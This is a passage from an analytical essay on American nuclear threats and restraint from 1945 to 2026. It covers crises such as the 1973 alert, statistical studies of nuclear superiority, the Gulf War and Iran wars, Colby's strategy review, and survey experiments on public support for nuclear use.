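On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. By 24 October the Israelis had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a UN ceasefire, and President Anwar Sadat asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, told Nixon that if the Americans would not join, his government might have to consider acting alone.

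That night Kissinger and other senior officials put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on a higher state of alert, while Nixon apparently slept. They replied to Brezhnev in Nixon's name, warning of "incalculable consequences" if the Soviet Union sent troops on its own. Unlike the alert of 1969, this one became public within hours, and its purpose was fairly clear.

In another message, the United States told Sadat that it could not agree to his request, and asked him to consider what would happen to his country if the two nuclear powers confronted each other there. Downes and Glaser treat this as a borderline case of nuclear compellence, because Sadat could have read the message as a demand to withdraw the request and a hint of nuclear war. They think he very likely had other reasons to comply.

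Sadat dropped his request the next day and asked for a UN force without superpower troops. No Soviet troops went in. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later wrote that the alert had puzzled the leadership, which had not decided to intervene and did not want a war with the United States over Egypt. If he is right, the alert did not reverse a decision to intervene, though it may have prevented one. The United States also pressed Israel to let supplies reach the trapped Egyptians, which dealt with the grievance that had started the crisis.

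Advocates of nuclear superiority still cite the 1973 American alert as evidence that superiority is useful. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) object that such accounts leave out concessions by the stronger side and treat the nuclear balance as the deciding factor. By 1973 each superpower could have destroyed the other, so it is hard to see what extra American warheads would have added to the alert.

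### Counting threats and crises

Individual cases are hard to interpret, so some political scientists have tried statistics. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that states with more warheads than their opponents prevailed more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at making threats work. The second column of figures comes from Sechser and Fuhrmann's fuller account in *Standoffs*.

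| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | International Crisis Behavior | Militarized Compellent Threats, which Sechser built |
| Cases | 20 crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides, giving 52 observations | 210 threats from 1918 to 2001, giving 242 pairs of states |
| Comparison | States with more warheads against states with fewer | States making threats with nuclear weapons against those without |
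| Meaning of success | A state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target met every demand and the challenger used no force |
| Success rates | 53 percent with more warheads, 15 percent with fewer | 20 percent with nuclear weapons, 32 percent without |

Kroenig's argument compares what a state would lose by giving way, *V*, with what it would lose in a nuclear war, *C*. If standing firm would succeed unless it led to war, it is worth a risk of war up to *V*/*C*. A state with a larger arsenal could destroy more of the enemy's weapons and suffer less damage itself, so its *C* is lower and it can accept more risk. Halving *C* doubles the acceptable risk. The arithmetic is correct, but *C* may be so large for both sides that the difference hardly matters to a leader. Charles Glaser makes a related objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Kroenig's later book, arguing that the book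 fails to overcome the old case against superiority when both sides can destroy each other.

The data are also thin. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that Kroenig counts the same crisis once as a victory and once as a defeat. Kroenig (2013) replies in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that the two sides in a crisis can both achieve their goals or both fail, so each needs its own entry. When he counts by crisis instead, he still finds that a state with more warheads succeeded in 55 percent of crises (11) and a state with fewer succeeded in 20 percent (4). With so few cases, recoding a few of them would make a large difference.

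Researchers also disagree about how to count allies' warheads. In the 1961 Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union had fewer warheads than the United States but more than Britain or France. Kroenig's method counts Soviet success against Britain and France as four observations in which the side with more warheads won. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the advantage of having more warheads disappears once they count American warheads on behalf of American allies. Kroenig answers that allies do not always act together, as in 1956, when the United States pressed Britain and France to leave Suez. He also reran his analysis without states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and says his result held. Both sides have a point, but it makes little sense to leave out the American arsenal in the Berlin case.

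In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear states did even worse against targets without nuclear weapons, succeeding in only 16 percent of cases. Kroenig thinks results like these are too strange to trust, because they suggest that weakness helps a state coerce others. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states make threats in harder cases, which could explain the result. They found that the stakes for nuclear states were if anything lower, since 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states.

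The 20 percent is also based on only ten successes. Perkovich notes that three of the ten are one event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy guns from around Sarajevo, counted once each for the United States, Britain and France. The failures also contain repeats, including three entries for the demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, so removing all the repeats would not clearly strengthen the opposing argument. In a separate test of 348 territorial disputes, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states won concessions in 35 percent of cases and non-nuclear states in 36 percent.

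Later work has mostly contradicted Kroenig. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that his result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the model. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports a similar finding by Logan, who also showed that a state's total warhead count is a poor guide to how many warheads it can deliver.

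But neither dataset tests nuclear threats very directly, because most of the cases did not involve one. Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in only 6 of the 50 pairs in which a nuclear state made a compellent threat, and in 17 percent of Kroenig's. The United States did not threaten to bomb Belgrade with nuclear weapons over Kosovo, so its failure there is weak evidence of what such a threat would have achieved. Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset also excludes demands made during a war, so it omits the Korean armistice.

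Downes and Glaser found ten compellent demands since 1945 that a state backed with a nuclear threat. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Cuba is the only American success among them that did not follow a detonation, and in exchange Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

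They also explain why the side with the bigger arsenal does not win more reliably. A government that feared the bomb enough to give way would usually have stayed out of the crisis. The governments that do enter one have already taken the other side's weapons into account and care a great deal about the issue. North Vietnam, for example, had been fighting a nuclear power for years when it ignored Nixon's threats in 1969. The exception is when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan.

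### Whether a threat can count as restraint

The United States gained much less from nuclear threats than Dulles claimed, so successful threats cannot explain why it did not use the bomb again. Officials also treated threats as a normal part of statecraft, which is evidence against a strong taboo in Washington in the 1950s. A president who thought nuclear use out of bounds would be unlikely to have publicly compared it to firing a bullet. Acheson's retort to Symington supports the explanation that using the bomb would have been politically damaging, and the caution of 1958 and 1973 fits fear of a war with the Soviet Union at least as well.

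Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, argued in 1981 that the United States had used nuclear weapons many times, in the way that someone uses a gun by pointing it at another person's head. The comparison works best for threats meant to force an opponent to act. A shopkeeper who keeps a gun under the counter to deter robbers also relies on a threat, but most people judge him differently from a robber. American leaders saw themselves as the shopkeeper in Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, but they looked more like the robber to Beijing, which regarded the islands in the strait as Chinese territory.

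Both comparisons leave out the people who would have died, most of whom had no say in the dispute. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars, which would be wrong even if no baby were killed or injured. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, replied that the babies would suffer terribly, whereas people under a nuclear threat can mostly get on with their lives. That makes the threat less cruel but does not justify carrying it out.

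Much therefore depends on whether the threat was sincere. A president who had privately ruled out nuclear use was deceiving his opponent and risking war, while one who meant the threat had already accepted the killing. In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), a study of these crises, the political scientist Richard Betts concluded that presidents were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared for what would follow if a threat failed. They may not have known themselves what they would do.

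The best evidence of restraint comes from cases where a threat failed and the president chose not to carry it out, as when Hanoi ignored Nixon's deadline in 1969.

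## 1991 to 2026: wars against states without nuclear weapons

In Korea and Vietnam, American officials had to consider how the Soviet Union or China might respond to a nuclear attack. They had no such worry in the 1991 Gulf War, because the Soviet Union was not going to fight for Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But Iraq had chemical weapons and the world's fourth-largest army, and many experts expected heavy American casualties. American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Taboo*.

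### The genie

In mid-October 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options. "Let's not even think about nukes," Powell answered, adding that they were not going to let that genie loose. Cheney agreed but wanted a study anyway.

In his memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), Powell writes that a handful of officers studied the question in secret and found that seriously damaging one Iraqi armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small tactical nuclear weapons. Cheney reportedly remembered the figure as 17. Powell showed Cheney the study and then had it destroyed. He wrote that it confirmed any doubts he had about whether such weapons were practical on a battlefield.

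Tannenwald thinks the desert offered very favourable conditions for small nuclear weapons, because Iraq had massed troops and underground sites there and southern Kuwait had few civilians at risk. Powell's study suggests that she is too optimistic about using them against troops, and the JASON scientists had reached a similar conclusion about Vietnam. But Powell objected before he had seen any numbers. He may have formed a low opinion of tactical nuclear weapons while serving in Germany, or he may simply have thought using them was unacceptable. His reference to the genie suggests that he was at least partly worried about the precedent.

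In December 1990, at Camp David, President George H. W. Bush decided that the United States would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. The war plans for the region contained no nuclear options. Cheney had raised the issue of using nuclear weapons, but few other senior officials seem to have done so. One White House official told Tannenwald that, to his knowledge, it never came up during the crisis.

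The officials Tannenwald quotes gave several reasons for restraint. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that", which is very close to what you would expect from someone who holds a taboo, although Tannenwald seems to have heard the remark second-hand. William Webster, the director of the CIA, said other people would find breaking the taboo so "appalling" that the United States should not consider it. A senior Army planner said, "You lose the moral high ground if you use one of those stupid things." Webster and the planner were talking mainly about America's reputation. Even so, attitudes had changed a lot since Eisenhower and Dulles tried to get rid of the "tabu".

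### The warning to Iraq

Bush kept his decision secret. On 9 January 1991 James Baker, the Secretary of State, met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and handed him a letter in which Bush warned Saddam Hussein of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker added that if Iraq used chemical weapons, the American people would demand revenge, and that the United States had the means to take it. Neither Baker nor the letter mentioned nuclear weapons, but Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with them.

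Aziz read the letter and refused to take it. Iraq did not use chemical weapons, and Aziz later told a UN inspector that this was because it feared nuclear retaliation. But Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, which the same letter had forbidden in the same terms. Saddam may also have been saving his chemical weapons in case the coalition marched on Baghdad. The threat may have helped deter a chemical attack, but it can't have been as frightening as Aziz made it sound.

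The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in "The Commitment Trap" (2000) that this kind of ambiguity is risky. If Iraq had ignored the warning, Bush would have had to choose between using nuclear weapons, which he had privately ruled out, and showing that he had been bluffing. Bush, Baker and Powell revealed the bluff in their memoirs within eight years, which presumably made it harder for their successors to repeat.

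Baker's hint also contradicted an American promise. In 1978 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) unless they attacked it or its allies together with a nuclear-armed state. Iraq was a member and had no such partner. The Clinton administration repeated the promise in 1995. In 2010 the Obama administration dropped the exception for attacks made with a nuclear-armed state, but limited the promise to countries complying with their non-proliferation obligations. Officials said at the time that the promise therefore did not cover Iran or North Korea.

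A president can withdraw such a promise whenever he likes, so it is weak evidence of what he would do in a war. Tannenwald claims only that these promises and agreements increase the number of places where a government would have to defend using the bomb. That seems right for governments that care about justifying themselves in those places.

### Was the bomb simply unnecessary?

The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost about 150 Americans in combat. A realist would say that the United States did not use nuclear weapons because it did not need them. Tannenwald agrees, but argues that it had good conventional alternatives because of the stigma on nuclear weapons. If people had seen nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, nobody would have asked whether conventional forces could win without them.

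Some of the history supports her. Eisenhower tried hard to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary, and he also cut the Army because he thought nuclear weapons could do much of its work more cheaply. If the United States had kept to his policy for forty years, it would have had far fewer conventional forces to send to Kuwait.

But the United States abandoned that policy largely because the Soviet Union could retaliate. Once each side could destroy the other, NATO needed a way to stop Soviet tanks without starting a nuclear war. In the 1970s the Pentagon invested in guided weapons and better sensors to do this, and the United States used many of them against Iraq in 1991. Fear of Soviet retaliation therefore contributed a good deal to American conventional strength in that war, even though the fear had little to do with Iraq. Tannenwald's argument explains part of the build-up, but it doesn't show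 that the stigma was the main cause.

Her account of the taboo's side effects is more persuasive. Officials often said that the United States could do equivalent damage with conventional weapons and avoid the moral objections to nuclear ones. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to a small nuclear explosion, and its bombing of Iraq's infrastructure led indirectly to large numbers of civilian deaths. Powell would not consider using nuclear weapons on a division in the desert, but he recounts that he considered threatening to destroy the dams on the Tigris and Euphrates and flood Baghdad if Iraq used chemical weapons.

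### Buried targets and smaller bombs

After the Gulf War, George H. W. Bush withdrew nearly all American tactical nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, leaving some bombs in Europe. The United States then overthrew the Afghan government in 2001 and the Iraqi government in 2003 with conventional forces. Some officials still wanted a nuclear weapon for one military task, destroying deeply buried bunkers.

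George W. Bush's Nuclear Posture Review, which leaked in 2002, counted about 1,400 important underground sites around the world and found that existing weapons could not reach many of them. It also listed Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea as countries that might be involved in a nuclear contingency. The administration asked Congress for money to study a stronger nuclear earth penetrator, a bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes.

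Exploding a bomb even a few metres underground sends much more of its energy into the ground. In 2005 a committee of the National Research Council calculated that a penetrating bomb could do the same damage to a bunker as a surface explosion 15 to 25 times as powerful. But no bomb casing could survive going deep enough to contain the fallout. For a bunker in or near a city, the committee estimated from thousands of casualties to more than a million, depending mainly on the yield.

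Congress refused to fund the project, and the administration dropped it in 2005. David Hobson, the Republican congressman who led the opposition in the House, said he worried that some idiot might try to use the weapon, and he thought building it would undermine American efforts to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Pentagon continued to develop conventional penetrators, including a 30,000-pound bomb. This episode is probably the best evidence from the period for Tannenwald's reply to the realists, since Congress rejected the nuclear weapon partly because it was nuclear, and twenty years later the Air Force had a conventional one to use instead.

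The next proposal succeeded. In 2018 the first Trump administration called for a low-yield version of the warhead on the Trident submarine missile, and the Navy deployed it as the W76-2 in late 2019. Analysts outside the government estimate its yield at 5 to 8 kilotons, at most about half that of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials argued that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon to win a local war if it believed the United States could reply only with much bigger ones. Critics answered that Russian radar operators who saw a Trident missile coming could not know which warhead it carried.

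Smaller and more accurate weapons weaken the argument that nuclear use is wrong because it kills so many civilians, but not the belief that any nuclear explosion in war is unacceptable. Samuel Cohen, a weapons scientist at RAND, encountered that belief in 1965 when he described some unusual designs to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles at the enemy, with "only conventional effects on the target". Tannenwald reports that Cohen's audience was unanimously opposed, even to a version with the explosion taking place in the United States. This is one frustrated man's account of one meeting, but it suggests that reducing the damage may do little to remove the objection.

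### War with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again, on a much larger scale, from 28 February 2026. In the first war the US Air Force dropped 30,000-pound bombs on Iranian enrichment sites. *The Guardian* reported that week that some defence officials believed only a tactical nuclear weapon could completely destroy Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It also reported that Trump was not considering one.

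In the second war, American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of its senior military leadership. Iran attacked Israel and American bases around the Persian Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. On 7 April Trump wrote on social media that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal and open the strait. Later that day he announced a two-week ceasefire (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*).

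Trump had not mentioned nuclear weapons. Squassoni explains in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* that many specialists still thought he meant them, because they could not think what else would end a civilization. She judges that the threat was empty and possibly a ruse to create a dramatic backdrop for the ceasefire. Many countries and Pope Leo XIV criticized the threat.

On 23 April a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran. He said no, adding that the United States had "decimated" Iran "in a very conventional way" without one and that "a nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody." The first reason concerns military need, and the second sounds like the taboo. Neither is strong evidence of his motives, because he was speaking in public two days after extending the ceasefire, when he gave up little by ruling out nuclear weapons.

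Dumbacher, in *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, finds no public evidence that he considered using nuclear weapons, although he could have ordered their use on his own authority. Private records like those that revealed so much about Eisenhower and Nixon will not be available for this war for a long time.

In *Why Didn’t US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate*, Azodi says he thinks Iran's leaders did not take the danger seriously. He sees nothing in Iran's behaviour during the war to suggest that the possibility of American or Israeli nuclear use affected its decisions. Mohammad Reza Naghdi, a senior commander in the Revolutionary Guards, publicly warned that using nuclear weapons would be a "mistake", but only after the hostilities had ended.

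Iran accepted the ceasefire on the day of Trump's threat, which is some evidence against this view. But Iran did not give up much. Its foreign minister said that ships could pass through the strait only in coordination with the Iranian armed forces, and those forces then attacked and seized ships that did not follow Iranian terms. Talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April ended without an agreement. If the threat frightened Iran's leaders, the effect did not last long. They may also have feared further conventional bombing, which they had already experienced for over five weeks.

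The war was a harder test of the military explanation than the Gulf War, because conventional weapons did not give the United States everything it wanted. Dumbacher argues that no air campaign could have destroyed Iran's nuclear programme without ground troops. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Davenport notes that the United States might not have been able to find all of it. A nuclear bomb might have collapsed a deeper tunnel than a conventional one could, but the United States still could not have targeted uranium without knowing where it was.

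Azodi argues that the restraint is mainly political, because using nuclear weapons for limited aims would be so disproportionate that it would alienate allies and might break up the coalition fighting the war. He applies this to Britain in the Falklands, whose task force sailed with nuclear depth bombs on some ships and then removed them, and to Russia in Ukraine. Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities for years with little sign of moral restraint, so its decision not to use nuclear weapons is easier to explain by the consequences of using them or their limited usefulness than by a belief that using them would be wrong.

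### Nuclear primacy

In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia or China in a first strike, which would restore the nuclear primacy it may have had in 1961. Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union had when it collapsed, and 80 percent fewer missile submarines, which were rarely at sea. China had 18 missiles that could reach the American mainland.

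Lieber and Press modelled a surprise attack on Russia. They assigned the most accurate American warheads to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. They aimed at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, because Russia had poor warning of both. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is

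*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*c*)²)

where *R* is the distance at which the warhead would destroy the silo, and *c* is the radius within which half of such warheads land. If *R* and *c* are equal, *P* is 50 percent. If engineers halve *c*, *P* rises to 94 percent. Because *R* grows only with the cube root of the yield, getting the same result from a bigger bomb would take eight times the yield. This is why accuracy matters so much more than size.

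In the model, the attack destroyed every Russian long-range weapon. It still did so if American warheads were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. Lieber and Press said this did not guarantee that a real attack would succeed or make one likely.

Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that the United States was not seeking such a capability and had been reducing its forces. Other critics disputed the assumption of surprise, arguing that a nuclear war would most likely begin in a crisis, when Russia would have sent submarines to sea and dispersed its mobile missiles. Destroying every target would also be difficult, a problem Kennedy had faced in 1961. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 150 targets independently, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about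 22 percent.

In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Lieber and Press argued that technology was making retaliatory forces easier to destroy. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance in 2017. Radar satellites, drones and other sensors were also making mobile missiles easier to find. Greater accuracy would let an attacker use much smaller bombs, which they calculated could reduce the deaths from a strike on North Korean nuclear sites from millions to a number comparable to the deaths from conventional bombing.

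The estimates for silos are hard to dispute, but mobile forces are harder to find, because the attacker has to track all of them at once and the defender can use tunnels and decoys or keep moving. China has since built hundreds of new silos and now has around 600 warheads. A US first strike on China would be much harder now than in 2006, whether or not one could have succeeded then.

This period of possible primacy provides little evidence about restraint, because no American leader at the time is known to have wanted a war with Russia or China in which to use the advantage.

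### Colby's review

The Pentagon now seems to accept that its advantage over China is ending. In March 2026 it announced a nuclear strategy review under Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, in place of a formal Nuclear Posture Review. Colby previewed the review at a conference in Omaha on 5 August, saying that nobody would be able to "absolutely dominate" because the United States and China both had nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that this came close to recognising mutual vulnerability, which American governments have traditionally refused to do.

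NBC News reported that the review would put more emphasis on limited nuclear options for regional wars and less on damage limitation, the requirement that American forces be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they arrive. Colby explained part of the reasoning in a May speech, published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026). He said American strategy could not aim at total victory or assume that the United States would care more about the outcome than an opponent fighting close to home. According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, he thinks a local war that escalates is a greater danger than a surprise mass attack on the United States.

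In Omaha Colby was also unusually frank about why a president might not use nuclear weapons. He said political leaders would probably refuse if their only options would cause a catastrophe far out of proportion to the dispute. He wants to give them options they might accept, and hopes that opponents who know this will be more cautious. Kaysen reasoned similarly about Berlin in 1961. If Colby is right, a president's reluctance depends largely on how much damage an attack would do, and smaller weapons should make presidents less reluctant. But smaller weapons will make less difference than he expects if presidents object to using any nuclear weapon.

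Some Republicans in Congress who criticize the review want strategic superiority. They argue that threats to use tactical weapons are believable only if the United States would also win at every higher level of escalation, leaving the enemy no good reply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), which also criticizes the review, answers that this theory is as untested as Colby's.

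The association welcomes the move away from damage limitation but opposes more tactical weapons. Its paper *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that the old damage-limitation requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before they lose their missiles, and has made arsenals larger. It also points out that the United States already has low-yield weapons, including the W76-2 and the B61-12 bomb.

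Joe Cirincione, a longtime critic of nuclear weapons policy, wrote that almost every war game involving tactical nuclear weapons had escalated quickly into global war, according to Firstpost's *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026). The results of war games depend heavily on their rules and players, so this does not prove that a real war would escalate. But Colby's side has no better evidence that one would stay limited, because nobody has fought a nuclear war against an enemy who could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

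Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, says that the new options are meant mainly to deter and would make opponents less likely to use nuclear weapons first. He and Colby said that official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons would not change. They gave little indication of whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one, which is the most important question about the review for a taboo on first use.

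On 24 November the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, to drop the plans. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their description of tactical weapons as "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction". They wanted written answers by 15 December, according to the Greek magazine *Ptisi* (Karaiosifidis, 2026). The Pentagon had apparently not published the review by early December.

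### Restraint when it cost little

The best explanation for American restraint in these wars is that nuclear weapons had little military use. Conventional forces won quickly in 1991 and 2003, and nuclear weapons would not have solved the main problems that remained in Iran. Fear of retaliation explains little directly, though it is part of why the United States built such strong conventional forces. The United States did care about its allies and reputation in 1991, but those concerns never had to outweigh a serious military need for nuclear weapons.

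In one respect, the evidence for a taboo is stronger in this period than in any earlier one. In 1991 senior officials defended the special status of nuclear weapons, and Powell refused to discuss using them before he knew whether they would work. In the 2000s Congress rejected a nuclear weapon that had a plausible military purpose. But the strength of the taboo is hard to judge, because American forces were never in danger of a major defeat in these thirty years of wars. Korea is a better test of restraint, because Truman did not use the bomb there even while his army was retreating.

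A war over Taiwan might put them in that danger, against an opponent that could retaliate. Colby's review is meant for such wars.

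## 1945 to 2026: would the public have stopped a president?

Nixon cancelled Duck Hook in 1969 partly because he feared the reaction at home. According to the public-opinion explanation of nuclear restraint, presidents generally did not use nuclear weapons because they expected voters to punish them or their party. This explanation could be right even if presidents misjudged voters, because it depends on what presidents believed. But if they thought most voters would accept a nuclear attack, something else must have held them back.

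Voters could have punished a president after a nuclear attack but could not have prevented one, because the president has sole authority to order it. When *The New York Times* asked Trump in January 2026 whether anything limited his global powers, he named "my own morality" and his own mind. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* warns that these may also be the only constraints on his using nuclear weapons in Iran.

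Voters have even less influence over a president who cannot run again. In March 1955, with an election still ahead of him, Eisenhower publicly compared nuclear weapons to bullets. In 1958, when he could not seek a third term, he insisted on defending Quemoy with conventional weapons first. If fear of voters had restrained him, he should have been more cautious in 1955 than in 1958, although the Soviet arsenal had also grown by 1958, which may have made him more careful.

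### Polls during the Korean War

The polling company Gallup asked Americans about the atomic bomb several times during the war. The December 1950 figure below comes from Frog in Well's *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006), and the others come from Gallup.

| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1950 | Should the United States use the atom bomb in the war? | 28 percent should, 60 percent should not, 12 percent no opinion |
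| December 1950 | What should it do if China keeps sending hundreds of thousands of troops? (no answers suggested) | 26 percent said to use the bomb if necessary |
| 1951 | Should United Nations forces use it "on enemy military targets in Korea"? | 40 percent yes, another 10 percent yes with qualifications |
| November 1951 | What should the United States do next in the war? (no answers suggested) | 9 percent said to use the bomb, 27 percent to intensify the fighting |

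In August 1950, with American troops trapped around Pusan, Americans opposed using the bomb by two to one. By December, China had entered the war, and almost as many people proposed using the bomb unprompted as had accepted the idea in August when an interviewer suggested it, so support had probably risen a good deal. Truman therefore faced less resistance at home at about the time the Joint Chiefs were advising against the bomb and Attlee was hurrying to Washington.

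The 1951 results depended heavily on how Gallup asked the question. When Gallup proposed an atomic attack on military targets, half the public accepted it, at least with qualifications, but few people suggested one unprompted. The polls don't show whether support had really grown since August 1950 or whether mentioning military targets, or the United Nations, made the idea sound better.

Officials' guesses about the public varied. In 1948 George Allen of the State Department thought voters might force a reluctant president to use the bomb. According to NSC 68, Americans would "probably rally" behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while Western Europeans would have more doubts (Schwartz 2024). NSC 68 still ruled out attacking first. Eisenhower was gloomier in 1958, guessing that half of Americans opposed his policy, which was not far from what Gallup had found in 1951.

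National percentages also don't measure the risk of demonstrations, which was part of what worried Nixon. A determined minority can make a war very hard to continue even if most voters would go along with the president.

### The al-Qaeda experiment

Someone who told Gallup in 1950 that the United States should not use the bomb might have thought that using it was wrong or that it would not work. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tried to separate these two reasons. They gave Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians.

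In every version of the story, the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory. The researchers varied the conventional strike's chance of success and assigned each respondent to one version at random:

- When the conventional strike also had a 90 percent chance, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear one.
- When it had a 70 percent chance, about 39 percent did.
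- When it had a 45 percent chance, about 51 percent did.

A taboo should make people refuse to use a nuclear weapon even when it works better, but about a third of the public apparently changed its mind because the weapon worked better. Press and colleagues conclude that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness. Those who opposed the nuclear strike seemed mostly to fear setting a precedent that other countries might use against the United States or its allies. That concern is much closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to Tannenwald's taboo.

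But "weak" may be an overstatement. Nearly half the respondents still did not prefer the nuclear strike when it was twice as likely to stop al-Qaeda from getting the bomb. If these respondents took the story seriously, they were accepting a large extra risk of a nuclear attack by terrorists to avoid using a nuclear weapon in a remote place.

A president worried about voters would care more about whether people would approve of the nuclear strike once the United States had carried it out, which the researchers also asked. Roughly half said they would approve even when the strike had no military advantage, and about three-quarters said so when the advantage was largest. Many people who would have advised against the strike would not have blamed the president for it.

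### Twenty thousand soldiers or a city

Sagan and Valentino's 2017 study, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, described a choice involving many more deaths. In its scenario, Iran attacks the United States, and American forces get stuck in a ground war. The president can either fight on and win, with about 20,000 American soldiers killed, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of a strike that killed 2 million civilians, although slightly fewer than half preferred it to the ground war.

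The result was similar in other countries. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, summarise a 2022 study in which Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed the public in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. People generally preferred conventional weapons but would support nuclear ones that worked better. Their support declined as the number of civilian deaths rose.

Schwartz ran similar experiments in the United States and India, varying which country used the bomb. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of people supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, and that they were no less tolerant of its use by an ally or partner than by their own government. These results fit poorly with the view of officials in the 1950s, who expected allied and Asian opinion to be much harsher than American opinion. However, none of the targets in his scenarios had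 nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason than the British of 1950 to fear being bombed in return.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied the expected military deaths from 100 to 40,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save. They then offered respondents two nuclear strikes, one killing 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Some people who had rejected the smaller strike now accepted it as the lesser evil. A president usually has a lot of influence over which options the public hears about, so he could use this effect to win support.

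Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) present the main challenge to these findings in *The Stopping Power of Norms*. They reran the Iran experiment but also let some people say in their own words what the United States should do. Most rejected both the bombing and the ground war, and suggested negotiating, withdrawing or attacking military targets from the air. Similarly, Gallup found in 1951 that far more people accepted using the bomb than suggested it.

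Over 80 percent of respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, and those who agreed were less likely to approve the strike. Asking people to think about law and ethics beforehand also made them much less likely to support it. In a related paper, Carpenter and Montgomery found the reverse effect, with people who had just considered bombing the Iranian city more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal, according to UMass Amherst.

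So the same person may accept or reject a nuclear strike depending on what he has just been thinking about. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that journalists, generals and members of Congress can strengthen restraint by talking about the law. But in a real crisis the president would probably speak first and talk about American soldiers.

### What soldiers think

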